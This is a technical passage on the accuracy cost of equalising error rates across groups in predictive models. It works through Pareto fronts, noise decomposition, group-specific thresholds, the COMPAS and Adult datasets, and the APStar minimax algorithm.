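R_g(h) = E[ C_g(X) × (1 − C_g(X)) | G = g ] + E[ (C_g(X) − h(X))² | G = g ]

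The expression before the plus sign is the group's noise under this loss, which no model can change. The expression after it is the squared distance between the model and the group's own best predictor. (Martinez and colleagues add up the squared errors for both outcomes, so their figures are twice as large.) Every model on the front minimises a weighted sum of the group risks, and for weights μ_g that model is

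h(x) = Σ μ_g p(x|g) C_g(x) / Σ μ_g p(x|g)

Here p(x|g) measures how common the features x are in group g. The model is an average of the groups' own best predictors, and giving group B more weight moves the model closer to B's best predictor. A similar result holds for cross-entropy, another common loss for predicted probabilities, but with a different measure of distance.

In the worked example, the noise under the Brier score is 0.070 for A and 0.182 for B. If B gets all the weight, the formula gives the minimax model, which assigns B's own probabilities to the two cells. A's distance from its own best predictor is then

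0.8 × 0.20² + 0.2 × 0.60² = 0.104

Using B's best predictor raises A's risk by 0.104, to 0.174. This is still below B's risk of 0.182, because B has 0.112 more noise than A. The front ends at this predictor, so no model on the front has equal risks.

The same comparison determines whether any two groups can reach equal risk, as long as the model class contains a best predictor for each. Some model on the front has equal risks if the noisier group's extra noise is no larger than the increase in the other group's risk when it has to use the noisier group's best model instead of its own. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* proves this for linear regression, where each group has its own linear relation between features and outcome. Two groups with equal noise can therefore always reach equal risk on the front.

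This is Liang and colleagues' test for whether inputs are group-balanced or group-skewed, stated in terms of noise. It also explains the skew in the worked example under 0-1 loss, where B has 0.16 more noise than A but A loses only 0.12 under B's best rule.

The test works because the front is an unbroken curve from the model that is best for A to the model that is best for B, and A's risk rises along it while B's falls. The curve is unbroken because the designer may randomise. If A has the lower risk at the start and B has the lower risk at the end, the curve must cross the line of equal risk. If A still has the lower risk at the end, the curve never reaches that line.

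A fairly small change makes the worked example balanced. Suppose that 15% of B's members in cell 1 have a positive outcome instead of 25%. B's noise falls to 0.16, which is still twice A's, but the difference of 0.08 is now less than the 0.12 that B's best rule adds to A's risk. A group-blind designer can then give both groups a risk of 0.18 by predicting "positive" for a random five-sixths of the people in cell 2 and for nobody in cell 1.

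| Positive outcomes among B in cell 1 | B's noise | A's risk under B's best rule | Lowest equal risk | Necessary part of the price | Unnecessary part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.072 | 0.082 |
| 15% | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.060 | 0 |

A difference in noise between groups rules out equal risk on the Pareto front only when it is large relative to the extra error from sharing one model. Groups that need very different predictions can reach equal risk more easily, because the designer has more room to trade one group's errors for the other's.

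The published version of *Algorithm Design* (2026) concludes that lowering accuracy for both groups to narrow the gap is justified if and only if the inputs are skewed. "Justified" here means only that some designers who value both lower errors and a smaller gap would accept the change. With balanced inputs, all of them would reject it. The theorem does not settle the moral question of whether designers ought to care about the gap for its own sake.

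It is not clear whether skewed or balanced inputs are more common. Liang and colleagues examined two healthcare datasets and found one skewed. The other was an unusual balanced case in which each group's best model already had equal risks. They suggest that skew is likely when features mean the same thing for both groups but are measured less accurately for one, as when hospitals keep poorer records for low-income patients. Estimates from a limited sample can also misclassify a dataset as skewed or balanced. *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Liu and Molinari, 2024) provides estimators for each group's best point and for the distance between an existing algorithm and the fairest point on the frontier, along with ways to measure their uncertainty.

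### When one model is best for every group

The Pareto front can shrink to a single point, at which every group has its lowest possible risk. This happens when group membership adds no information about the outcome once the features are known, the case covered by Lemma 4.3 in Martinez and colleagues' paper. C_A(x) and C_B(x) are then equal for every x, so their weighted average is the same whatever the weights. It also happens when the features determine a person's group, because only one group then has members with any given features and the weights cancel out of the formula.

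But the lowest possible risks may still differ. Suppose 10% of people in one cell and 50% in another have positive outcomes, regardless of group. In one group, 80% are in the 10% cell, so the group's noise is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.18. In another group, only 20% are in that cell, so the noise is 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.50 = 0.42. The same rule is best for both groups, so knowing a person's group would not improve it. A group-blind designer can narrow the gap only by making worse predictions in the 10% cell. This raises both groups' risks, which become equal only at 0.50.

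When a group-blind model is as accurate for every group as a group-aware one would be, no group loses accuracy because the model must also serve others. If the groups' risks still differ, all the accuracy lost by equalizing them is unnecessary harm. Martinez and colleagues conclude that exact equality in these cases requires either unnecessary harm or better features.

### The price for a group-aware model

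When a model uses group membership, its features reveal the group, and the accuracy lost by forcing equal risk has a simple formula. If the model class is again unrestricted, the designer can set predictions separately for each group and give every group a risk equal to its own noise, N_g. The lowest global risk is then the sum of w_g × N_g, where w_g is the group's share of the population.

Now require equal risk. No group's risk can go below its own noise, so the shared risk must be at least as high as the noise of the noisiest group, N_max. The designer can reach exactly that level by reversing a random share of the predictions for the other groups. The price is therefore

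price = N_max − Σ w_g × N_g = Σ w_g × (N_max − N_g)

In the worked example, the noise is 0.08 for A and 0.24 for B, so the price is

0.8 × (0.24 − 0.08) + 0.2 × (0.24 − 0.24) = 0.8 × 0.16 = 0.128

The designer has to reverse about 19% of the predictions for A, which adds nearly 13 mistakes per hundred people. B's predictions do not change, so nobody in B benefits and all of the lost accuracy is unnecessary harm. By comparison, 0.072 of the group-blind accuracy loss of 0.154 was necessary.

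In this example, using group membership lowers the price under 0-1 loss but raises it under the Brier score, from 0.073 to 0.8 × 0.112 = 0.090. The Brier price rises because the unconstrained model improves, with its lowest global risk falling from 0.109 to 0.092, while the best equal-risk model hardly improves.

The formula also shows that lowering the noise in the noisier group reduces the accuracy lost by equalising the risks. Suppose the clinic introduces a second test that predicts the disease well in group B and lowers B's noise from 0.24 to 0.08. Both groups then have the same noise, and the most accurate group-aware model has a risk of 0.08 for each, so equal risk requires no loss of accuracy. Without the second test, the designer could equalise the risks only at 0.24. A group-blind designer would benefit as much only if the same rule, using the new result, were best for both groups.

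A useful measurement can increase the accuracy lost to equal risk. If the new test worked only for A and lowered its noise to 0.02, the loss would rise to 0.8 × 0.22 = 0.176. A would be better off and nobody would be worse off, but equal risk would require closing a wider gap. If the test lowered A's noise to 0.02 and B's to 0.08, both groups would gain and the loss would be 0.048.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

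Chen and colleagues argued in 2018 that designers should find out why error rates differ before they constrain a model to equalise them. If the gap comes from bias, the type of model fits one group better than another, and a more flexible type may help. If it comes from variance, often because the training data has few examples of a group, the designer should collect more. If it comes from noise, neither step will help, and the designer has to measure new variables about people. Corrections that alter a finished model's predictions add bias or variance for one group, and Chen and colleagues consider them reasonable only when the model is already close to the best possible and no further variables are available.

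Training a separate model for each group isn't a reliable way to reach equal risk. In preliminary tests, it raised the error rates of both groups because each model had fewer training examples.

To tell lack of data from noise, they trained models on larger and larger samples and fitted a curve to each group's error:

error with n examples = α × n^(−β) + δ

More examples shrink the part of the error that depends on n, but even unlimited data would leave a constant error δ, which consists of noise and any remaining bias. The method was applied to three datasets, with the recorded outcomes taken as correct.

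The clearest case of too little data involved predicting reviewers' ratings, from 1 to 5, from the text of 13,244 book reviews on the website Goodreads. Only 18% of the reviews were about books by women. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, had a mean squared error of 0.358 for books by women and 0.224 for books by men. The constants in the fitted curves were almost the same, at 0.0013 and 0.0011, so by this estimate noise accounted for practically none of the gap. In another test, Chen and colleagues kept 1,939 training reviews of books by men and increased the number for books by women from a tenth of that to an equal number, and the error for books by women fell below the error for books by men.

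That second test is better evidence than the fitted constants. Taken literally, constants near 0.001 would mean that a model with enough reviews could predict each reviewer's star rating almost exactly, which is hard to believe. Chen and colleagues also tried the curves on artificial data with known noise and reported that the constants were difficult to estimate accurately.

The results on income data were more mixed. The Adult dataset contains census records for 32,561 Americans. Chen and colleagues used it to train a random forest to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, without sex as an input. The model's error rate was 8.5 percentage points higher for men than for women, with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 6.9 points. But it missed 44.8% of high-earning women, compared with 38.8% of high-earning men. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people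 cut this gap in false negative rates by 40%. The fitted curves predicted that gaps of about 4 points in false negative rates and 8 points in false positive rates would remain with unlimited data.

Some of what remains may be noise. Chen and colleagues estimated noise at 10% to 19% for men and 4% to 7% for women by checking how often people with similar records had different outcomes. Women make up a third of the dataset, so by the group-aware formula these ranges imply between one and five extra mistakes per hundred people, all of them about women. But another estimation method put men's noise at no more than 4%, which contradicts the lower limit of 10%. Both methods show that men's incomes are harder to predict from these features, but they differ on how much harder. *Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations* (2025) compares noise estimators on artificial datasets and gives minimum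 sample sizes that depend on the number of features.

Chen and colleagues also looked for places where a new measurement might help. Among people in executive or managerial jobs, the model missed 41.2% of the women with high incomes but only 15.7% of the men. In all other jobs the figures were closer, at 54.3% for women and 46.1% for men. The "managerial" category may cover a wider range of salaries for women than the other features can account for. If so, more detailed job categories would reduce the gap.

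Noise probably mattered most in the hospital data. The task was to predict which intensive-care patients would die in hospital, using clinical notes from the first 48 hours of their stay. The data covered 25,879 adults at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Errors differed significantly between the five self-reported ethnic groups, and neither group size nor death rate fully explained the differences. White patients made up 71% of the data but did not have the lowest error. Hispanic and Black patients had similar death rates, 10.3% and 10.9%, but very different errors.

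Chen and colleagues sorted the notes by topic to find where the error rates differed. For notes about cancer, error rates ranged from 12% for Hispanic patients to 30% for patients recorded as "Other". The 12% figure is uncertain because the Hispanic group contained only 832 people, and only a fraction of them had cancer. Enlarging the training set did not reliably reduce the error for cancer patients in every group, so Chen and colleagues recommended collecting more features, such as laboratory results and a fuller medical history, instead of adding more patients.

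When more examples would help, a designer has to decide how many to take from each group. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* derives the best split for a linear model shared by two groups. If the designer already knows how the features are distributed in each group, the best plan takes more examples from a group with noisier outcomes or more variable features, or one whose errors the designer weights more heavily. If the designer has to learn those distributions from the same sample, and the relation between features and outcomes differs greatly between the groups, roughly equal numbers are better. So if a lender's groups differ this much and it has no other data on applicants' features, it should collect repayment records from a similar number of borrowers in each group, even if it weights one group's errors more.

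### Later work on noise and lack of data

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, studied variance directly by training many models on random resamples of the same data. On COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, they trained 101 random forests. For about half the people in the test set, two models picked at random would agree less than 70% of the time. For nearly a quarter, they would agree only about half the time, as they would by chance. On the Adult income data, the models disagreed more about men than about women. Cooper and colleagues then combined the models and declined to classify people when the models disagreed too much. They found that this made predictions on most of the standard datasets in fairness research close to fair, before they applied any fairness method.

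The result casts doubt on earlier measurements of unfairness that relied on a single trained model, but it doesn't show that more data would have closed the gaps. Models disagree when they have too few examples, and they also disagree about people whose outcome really is close to a coin toss. Declining to classify those people removes noise from the error rate along with variance. Disagreement about them also adds very little to a group's risk under the formula for 0-1 loss, since q × (1 − 2n) is close to zero when n is close to one half.

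Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination*, asked how accurate any classifier could be under a given fairness constraint if the designer knew the data distribution perfectly. They call the limits that the data impose "aleatoric" discrimination, and the gap between a real classifier's accuracy and the best achievable accuracy "epistemic" discrimination. One of their constraints is equal accuracy across groups. The price of equal risk is how much that constraint lowers the best achievable accuracy, so their method separates this price from accuracy lost to poor training.

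On standard tabular datasets with enough data, Wang and colleagues found that the best existing fairness methods already came close to the limit, so a better algorithm could gain little. When groups had different patterns of missing values, the limit itself became worse and the fairness methods became much less effective. Because no algorithm can recover information that was never recorded, they recommend collecting data for a group with many missing features before trying a more complex model.

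If nobody is at fault for noise, perhaps a designer should not try to equalise the errors it causes. *Accounting for Model Uncertainty in Algorithmic Discrimination* (2021) proposes equalising only the errors that come from uncertainty about the model, which more data or a better model could remove, and not those that come from noise. It argues that equalising all errors can force a model to make wrong predictions about people whose outcomes were never in doubt. This happens in the worked example, where a group-aware designer has to reverse correct predictions about A to match the error rate that noise causes in B.

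The proposal avoids that kind of unnecessary harm, but it treats noise as a fixed fact about a group. Institutions choose which features to record, and their choices may have favoured some groups. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) found that American lenders face more uncertainty when they judge the default risk of historically under-served groups. According to Stanford HAI, a research institute, they estimated that credit scores were about 5% less accurate at predicting default for minority borrowers than for others, and about 10% less accurate for the poorest fifth of borrowers than for higher-income borrowers. They also tried scoring models tuned to minority and low-income borrowers, but these hardly helped. The main problem was that many of these borrowers had taken out few loans and had few or no credit cards, so their credit files contained little to predict from.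 A lender that equalised only its model errors would leave this gap unchanged, although records of other payments, such as rent, might reduce it.

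## How the price depends on which error is equalised

Instead of equalising overall error across groups, a designer can equalise only the false positive rates (predictive equality), only the false negative rates (equality of opportunity), or both (equalised odds). The increase in global risk depends on which requirement the designer chooses.

### What an equal total can hide

In the worked example, the best group-blind equal-risk rule predicts "positive" for everyone in cell 2 and for a random eighth of cell 1. For 1,000 members of each group, it produces these counts on average:

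| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People with a positive outcome | 80 | 360 |
| People with a negative outcome | 920 | 640 |
| False positives | 255 | 115 |
| False negatives | 35 | 175 |
| All mistakes | 290 | 290 |
| False positive rate | 27.7% | 18.0% |
| False negative rate | 43.8% | 48.6% |

If "positive" means that a patient has a disease, most mistakes about group A are needless follow-up appointments, while most about group B are missed illnesses. An auditor who compared only total mistakes would find no difference between the groups.

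The term "overall accuracy equality" can also mislead. *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* (Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng, 2022) defines it as groups having the same sum of true positive rate and true negative rate, regardless of how common each outcome is. By that definition the rule in the table is unequal, with a sum of 128.5% for A and 133.4% for B.

The price can differ greatly between these requirements. In the worked example, the most accurate group-blind rule labels everyone negative. This rule misses every sick patient in both groups, but it satisfies equalised odds, so the price of equalised odds is zero, compared with 0.154 for equal risk.

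A designer who can use group membership would start from a better rule, which predicts "positive" only for members of B in cell 2. That rule has a false positive rate of 0% for A and 6.3% for B, and a false negative rate of 100% for A and 55.6% for B. To equalise either rate, or both, with the least loss of accuracy, the designer would stop predicting "positive" for anyone in B.

| What the designer equalises | Risk of A | Risk of B | Global risk | Price |
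| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.112 | 0 |
| False positive rates, false negative rates or both | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.136 | 0.024 |
| Overall error rates | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.240 | 0.128 |

The choice of error also determines which group is harmed. Equalising overall error harms only A, while equalising either of the other rates harms only B, which already had the higher risk. In B, the clinic would miss all 360 sick people in every thousand, instead of 200 of them.

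### Why each group gets its own threshold

With only two cells, the designer has few rules to choose from. Suppose instead that the probability of a positive outcome, C, varies continuously from person to person. Without a fairness constraint, the most accurate group-aware rule predicts "positive" whenever C is above one half, regardless of group.

Zeng and colleagues worked out how a constraint changes this rule. They used the Neyman-Pearson lemma, which identifies the best statistical test with a given rate of false alarms. A Lagrangian, which adds the constraint to the quantity being minimised, gives the same thresholds. For equality of opportunity, suppose the unconstrained rule has a higher true positive rate in A than in B. Let f be the probability that a rule predicts "positive" for a given person. Let q_A be the share of the whole population who belong to A and have a positive outcome,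 and define q_B in the same way for B.

First, write down the global risk. Predicting "negative" is wrong with probability C and predicting "positive" is wrong with probability 1 − C, so

R = E[C] + E[ f × (1 − 2C) ]

Next, write the true positive rate as an average over the whole population:

TPR_A = E[ f × C × 1{G = A} ] / q_A

The factor 1{G = A} is 1 for members of A and 0 for everyone else. The formula for B has the same form. The Lagrangian then adds the gap between the two rates, multiplied by a number t:

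L = R + t × (TPR_A − TPR_B)

Each person contributes to L separately. Predicting "positive" instead of "negative" changes L by

- 1 − 2C + t × C / q_A for a member of A
- 1 − 2C − t × C / q_B for a member of B

To minimise L, the rule predicts "positive" exactly when this change is negative. Solving for C gives the two thresholds:

- group A: C > q_A / (2q_A − t)
- group B: C > q_B / (2q_B + t)

Finally, the designer chooses t so that the two groups' true positive rates match. At t = 0 both thresholds are one half, and raising t moves A's threshold up and B's down. The same steps work for false positive rates. If A has the higher false positive rate, its threshold becomes (n_A + t) / (2n_A + t), where n_A is the share of the population who belong to A and have a negative outcome.

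Within a group, a threshold is the best rule because choosing someone with a higher C adds more to the true positive rate and less to the error. Using the same threshold for both groups would waste accuracy. Moving a threshold near one half loses almost no accuracy, because either prediction is about equally likely to be right. The loss grows as the threshold moves further from one half, so moving both thresholds part of the way loses less accuracy than moving one the whole way.

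The multiplier t is the marginal price of equality, measured in global risk. If the designer allows a gap of δ, reducing δ by one percentage point raises the lowest achievable global risk by about t/100. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024) proved in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* that t never falls as the allowed gap shrinks. A designer who accepts a small gap therefore avoids the reductions that add the most risk per percentage point.

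Suppose there are two equally large groups. In the first, every value of C between 0 and 1 is equally common. In the second, the density of C falls in a straight line from C = 0 to zero at C = 1. The base rates are one half and one third. With a common threshold of one half, both groups have an error rate of 25%, so equalising the error rates loses no accuracy. But the true positive rate is 75% in the first group and 50% in the second.

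Equality of opportunity moves the thresholds to about 0.60 and 0.40, which gives both groups a true positive rate of 64%. Both groups' error rates rise, to 25.9% and 26.1%, so the price is 0.010. The multiplier is about 0.081 when the gap reaches zero, so closing the last percentage point of the gap adds roughly eight mistakes per 10,000 people, while closing the first adds almost none.

When overall error is equalised, a group-aware designer loses accuracy at a constant rate. Closing the gap by one percentage point requires adding a point to the risk of the better-off group, A, which raises overall error by A's share of the population (0.8 points in the worked example). Any added mistakes have the same effect, so moving A's threshold is no better than reversing random predictions about A.

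Equalised odds is more demanding than equalising either error rate alone, because both groups must have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate. Each group's thresholds give a curve of possible pairs of rates, and the curve is usually worse for the group whose outcomes are harder to predict. The designer may have to mix two thresholds at random in the other group to bring it down to a pair that both can reach. *The Pokémon Theorem* measures this loss by the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, on the Adult income data, the COMPAS data and Californian census data, each split at random ten times. In all 30 cases, the highest value possible under equalised odds was the highest that any threshold rule could reach in the harder-to-predict group. On the Adult data, that value was 0.633, against 0.730 for the other group alone. By this measure, equalised odds levelled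 down, making the other group worse off without helping or harming the harder-to-predict group.

Some fairness measures do not always lead to thresholds. *Fair Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Predictive Parity* (Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng, 2022) studies the requirement that positive predictions be right equally often in every group. The share that are right depends on how many people the rule selects, so the constraint is not linear in the rule and the derivation above fails. Thresholds are still best if, in every group, the people selected by the unconstrained rule have a higher rate of positive outcomes than any group has overall. Otherwise, the most accurate rule may turn down the best-qualified members of a small, highly qualified group and accept weaker ones. If it chose the strongest, it would have to match their high rate of positive outcomes in the larger group, and so reject many qualified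 people there.

### When groups differ in their distribution of risk

Whether a gap in error rates is evidence of unfairness is a separate matter from what it costs to close. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue that it usually is not. They start from the costs and benefits of a decision. A court that detains a defendant before trial imposes a cost and may prevent a crime, so it should detain people whose risk is above

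cost of detention / benefit of preventing a crime

If society would detain four people to prevent one violent crime, the threshold for detention is a 25% risk. Applying it to everyone holds every defendant to the same standard. But a group's error rates depend on how its members' risks are distributed above and below the threshold. When two groups have different distributions of true risk, a single threshold will generally give them different error rates, even if every risk estimate is exactly right. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality, because error rates include people far from the threshold, whose cases are easy to decide. In the earlier example of two groups with 25% error, the true positive rates differ by 25 points, although the model gives everyone's true probability and uses one threshold.

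Corbett-Davies and Goel illustrated the point with COMPAS data from Broward County, Florida, where police rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. With a common threshold of 25%, the false positive rate was much higher for Black defendants. Yet the model was slightly better at ranking Black defendants by risk. It gave a randomly chosen reoffender a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender 76% of the time among Black defendants and 75% of the time among white defendants.

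They then deliberately made the scores for Black defendants less accurate, by grouping low-risk and high-risk people together and giving everyone in the group the average score. The false positive rate for Black defendants fell, and it matched the rate for white defendants once the ranking figure had dropped to 57% (50% is chance). A designer could therefore satisfy predictive equality by discarding information, but any Black defendants the court still detained would be held because of bad luck rather than because they were dangerous.

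The most efficient way to equalise the false positive rates in Broward County uses thresholds of 17% for white defendants and 31% for Black defendants. The 2018 text reverses the two, but this must be a slip. Black defendants had the higher false positive rate, so their threshold has to rise, and the text's later argument assumes that it does. Courts would then jail white defendants with a risk between 17% and 25%, although detaining them does more harm than good. They would release Black defendants with a risk between 25% and 31%, and if most violent crime happens within a community, Black residents would suffer most of the additional crimes. Both groups would be worse off than under the common threshold of 25%.

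This conclusion depends on counting victims and defendants together, since Black defendants whom the higher threshold keeps out of jail gain from it. It also assumes that detention does the same amount of harm whoever is detained. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that the harm may vary, and that a policymaker might set a higher threshold for single parents, for example. But this would justify a threshold based on the actual difference in harm, which need not be the threshold that equalises error rates. In the later version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) extend the criticism to a wider range of formal definitions of fairness. They found that these definitions typically lead to strongly Pareto dominated policies, meaning that some other policy would do better by every standard under consideration.

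The main reply to this argument is that nobody observes true risk. Courts have records of arrests and convictions, and heavier policing of some neighbourhoods leads to more arrests there for the same behaviour. Corbett-Davies and Goel themselves call biased outcome data "perhaps the most serious obstacle facing fair machine learning".

Suppose that 30% of the people in each of two groups commit an offence, but police catch two-thirds of the offenders in the first group and one-third in the second. The recorded base rates would be 20% and 10%. A model trained on these records would rate the first group as riskier, so a single threshold for both groups would in fact be stricter for the first.

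Equalising the recorded error rates wouldn't reliably fix this. A perfect tool that flagged every offender and nobody else would appear to have a false positive rate of 12.5% in the first group (10 uncaught offenders among 80 people without an arrest) and 22.2% in the second (20 among 90). Biased records therefore weaken the case for both a common threshold and equal error rates.

Other faults in the data are easier to repair. If the outcomes are accurate but past drug arrests exaggerate the risk of Black defendants, a group-aware model can learn to give those arrests less weight. Corbett-Davies and Goel recommend using arrests for violent crime as the outcome, because the racial mix of people arrested for it is close to what victims report. Unrepresentative samples also cause errors. For example, developers built one risk tool from 452 defendants in Ohio, and courts across the United States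 adopted it.

The distribution of risk also depends on which features a designer chooses. A bank could score applicants by postcode alone, ignoring their incomes and credit histories, and apply one threshold to everybody. Applicants with the same score would default equally often whatever their race, but the bank would turn away creditworthy people from poorer areas. Differences in estimated risk can thus result from a poor model.

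### A lower bound on error under equalised odds

Equalised odds alone does not rule out high accuracy, since a perfect predictor satisfies it. But a designer may also want the groups' selection rates to be close. Corollary D.1 of *The Pokémon Theorem* gives the least error that the two demands allow together. Let p be the base rate in the whole population, and p_A and p_B the base rates in the groups. Then

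error ≥ min(p, 1 − p) × (1 − selection gap / |p_A − p_B|)

The proof starts from the identity in the first section, by which a group's selection rate is FPR + base rate × (TPR − FPR). Under equalised odds both groups have the same TPR and FPR, so subtracting one group's selection rate from the other's leaves

selection gap = |p_A − p_B| × |TPR − FPR|

The global error is p × (1 − TPR) + (1 − p) × FPR. Replacing both weights, p and 1 − p, with the smaller of the two can only lower the total, so

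error ≥ min(p, 1 − p) × (1 − TPR + FPR) ≥ min(p, 1 − p) × (1 − |TPR − FPR|)

Substituting the selection gap divided by |p_A − p_B| for |TPR − FPR| gives the bound.

Take two equally large groups with base rates of 0.5 and 0.3, and a selection gap of 0.1. The overall base rate is 0.4, so

error ≥ 0.4 × (1 − 0.1 / 0.2) = 0.2

At least one prediction in five must be wrong, however good the data and the model. A rule with no false positives that catches half of the positive cases in each group achieves this minimum. It selects 25% of one group and 15% of the other. If the selection rates had to be equal, the minimum error would be 0.4, no better than predicting "negative" for everyone. If they could differ by 0.2, the difference in base rates, the minimum error would be zero.

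The bound sets a minimum error, so the price also depends on how accurate the unconstrained model would be. If that model had an error rate of 0.12, the two demands together would raise it by at least 0.08. It helps to let the groups' true and false positive rates differ slightly. If they may differ by up to ρ, then by a related theorem in the same paper, TPR − FPR in each group can be as large as (selection gap + ρ) / |p_A − p_B|. In the example, allowing ρ = 0.02 raises this limit from 0.5 to 0.6.

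### Whether accuracy and balanced errors rise together

Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, study scores instead of yes-or-no predictions. They assume that the score is calibrated for the population as a whole, so that among everyone with a score of 0.3, for example, 30% have a positive outcome. They then measure two kinds of unfairness:

- miscalibration, the difference between the groups' rates of positive outcomes among people with the same score
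- imbalance, the difference between the groups' average scores among people with the same outcome

Imbalance is the counterpart for scores of unequal false positive and false negative rates. Elzayn and Goldin average each measure with weights that are larger where there are more people and the groups are more evenly mixed. For an outcome with two values, they proved that

imbalance + miscalibration = MSE × (share of B among positives − share of B among negatives)

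MSE is the mean squared error of the score, or its Brier score. The proof splits the covariance between group membership and the outcome, first by score and then by outcome. The right-hand side, which Elzayn and Goldin call the total unfairness budget, is zero only if the score is perfect or the groups have the same base rate. For a fixed population, a more accurate score has a smaller budget, and they conclude that accuracy and fairness are complements.

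But a smaller total does not mean each part is smaller. In the worked example, B makes up 52.9% of the people with positive outcomes and 14.8% of those with negative outcomes, a difference of 38.1 percentage points. The most accurate group-blind model scores the two cells at 9% and 32%. The group-aware model uses each group's own probabilities.

| Score | MSE | Miscalibration | Imbalance | Total |
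| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group-blind | 0.109 | 0.045 | −0.003 | 0.042 |
| Group-aware | 0.092 | 0 | 0.035 | 0.035 |

Using group membership makes the score more accurate and reduces the total, as the identity requires, but it also increases the imbalance from almost nothing to 0.035. The group-blind model gives healthy members of the two groups about the same average score, while the group-aware model gives healthy members of B an average of 28% and healthy members of A an average of 8%. The gain in fairness comes entirely from better calibration.

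The total is also a signed sum, so unfairness towards one group can cancel unfairness towards the other. A score could have a total near zero while treating both groups badly in different ways. Elzayn and Goldin say that this cancelling is a fact about the arithmetic, which doesn't make it acceptable.

For a yes-or-no rule, the relevant accuracy is that of the score the rule implies, and a rule with a higher error rate can have a more accurate implied score. In the worked example, predicting "negative" for everyone has an error rate of 13.6%, while predicting "positive" only in cell 2 has an error rate of 20.8%. The first rule implies a score of 13.6% for everyone, which has an MSE of 0.118. The second rule implies scores that differ between the cells, and these have an MSE of 0.109. The second rule therefore has a smaller unfairness budget despite making more mistakes, so the identity does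 not imply that reducing the error rate reduces unfairness.

Elzayn and Goldin checked the identity on four standard datasets, including COMPAS, by giving models more and more features. The total of imbalance and miscalibration fell roughly in step with the squared error, although the split between the two shifted and parts of the total sometimes changed sign. When they penalised a model for imbalance, imbalance shrank but miscalibration grew, and the total rose because the model had become less accurate. With outcomes that take more than two values, such as incomes, a more accurate model may have a larger total.

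## Estimating the price from data

The worked example states the probability of a positive outcome in every cell, so its prices follow by arithmetic. A designer who starts from past records has to estimate them. The obvious method is to train one model without a fairness constraint and another with equal group risks, and then compare their error rates. But neither model will be the best of its kind, so the comparison mixes the price with the failings of both:

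measured difference = price + excess error of the equal-risk model − excess error of the unconstrained model

A model's excess error is its global risk minus the lowest global risk that the model class allows under the same requirement. Suppose that training on the worked example produces an equal-risk model with a risk of 0.310, when the minimum is 0.290, and an unconstrained model with a risk of 0.150, when the minimum is 0.136. The measured difference of 0.160 is close to the true price of 0.154 only because the two excess errors nearly cancel. If the unconstrained model had reached its minimum and the equal-risk model had stayed at 0.310, the difference would have been 0.174.

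### Measuring one model's price

An analyst usually splits the records into a training set for fitting models, a validation set for choosing between them, and a test set for the final comparison. The analyst fits the unconstrained model first, and it needs the same features, model class and amount of tuning as the constrained models.

One trained model is a weak basis for estimating the price, because another sample of the same size might have produced a different model. Cooper and colleagues warn that cross-validation, which trains a handful of models on overlapping parts of the data, can give unreliable error estimates when models vary a lot. They prefer to train many models on random resamples of the training set and test them all on the same people. An analyst can do this with and without the equal-error constraint, then report the average price and its spread.

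The next step is to trace the Pareto front by reweighting. Instead of global risk, training minimises

μ_A × R_A(h) + μ_B × R_B(h)

where the weights are positive and add up to one. Ordinary training on the worked example uses weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and raising μ_B gives B's errors more influence. Theorem 4.1 in the 2020 paper by Martinez and colleagues shows when this is enough to find the whole front. The model class must contain every blend of two of its models, and blending two models must never give a group more risk than the same blend of their risks. Every model on the front then minimises the weighted sum for some choice of weights. The model needs group labels during training but not when it makes predictions.

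The Brier score meets the condition on blending, and each choice of weights usually gives a different model. When the measure is the number of mistakes, many weights can give the same model. In the worked example, any weight on B below one half gives a rule that predicts "negative" in both cells, and any weight above one half gives a rule that predicts "positive" in cell 2. The random mixtures between those rules minimise the weighted sum only when the weight is exactly one half, where all of them tie. An analyst who tries a grid of weights will therefore find the two ends of the front and has to construct the mixtures separately.

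### Finding the minimax point with APStar

With two groups, a designer can simply try many weights and keep the model with the lowest worst-group risk. With eight groups, a grid of weights becomes far too large. Martinez and colleagues designed an algorithm called APStar, short for Approximate Projection onto Star Sets, which uses each trained model to decide which weights to try next:

1. Train a model with some starting weights, measure every group's risk on the validation set, and record the highest as the target to beat.
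2. Mark each group whose current risk is at or above the target.
3. Shift the weights part of the way towards the marked groups, sharing the added weight equally among them.
4. Train again with the new weights and measure the group risks again.
5. If the highest risk is now below the target, save the model and lower the target to that risk.
6. Return to step 2, and stop when the risks settle.

The length of each shift depends on a setting α between 0 and 1 and on a counter K, which starts at 1 and rises by one with every retraining. Rearranging the published update gives

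new weights = (1 − s) × old weights + s × equal weights on the marked groups

s = (1 − α) / (1 + (K − 1) × α)

The shifts therefore shrink while the algorithm fails to improve on the target. After an improvement, if K is above a chosen limit, the algorithm resets it to that limit, which makes the shifts longer again.

Take the variant of the worked example in which 15% of B's members in cell 1 have a positive outcome, and use the Brier score, with α at one half and the limit on K at 1. Starting from ordinary training, APStar moves half of A's remaining weight to B at each update:

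| Weight on B | Risk of A | Risk of B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 (ordinary training) | 0.073 | 0.185 |
| 0.6 | 0.099 | 0.147 |
| 0.8 | 0.121 | 0.137 |
| 0.9 | 0.135 | 0.135 |

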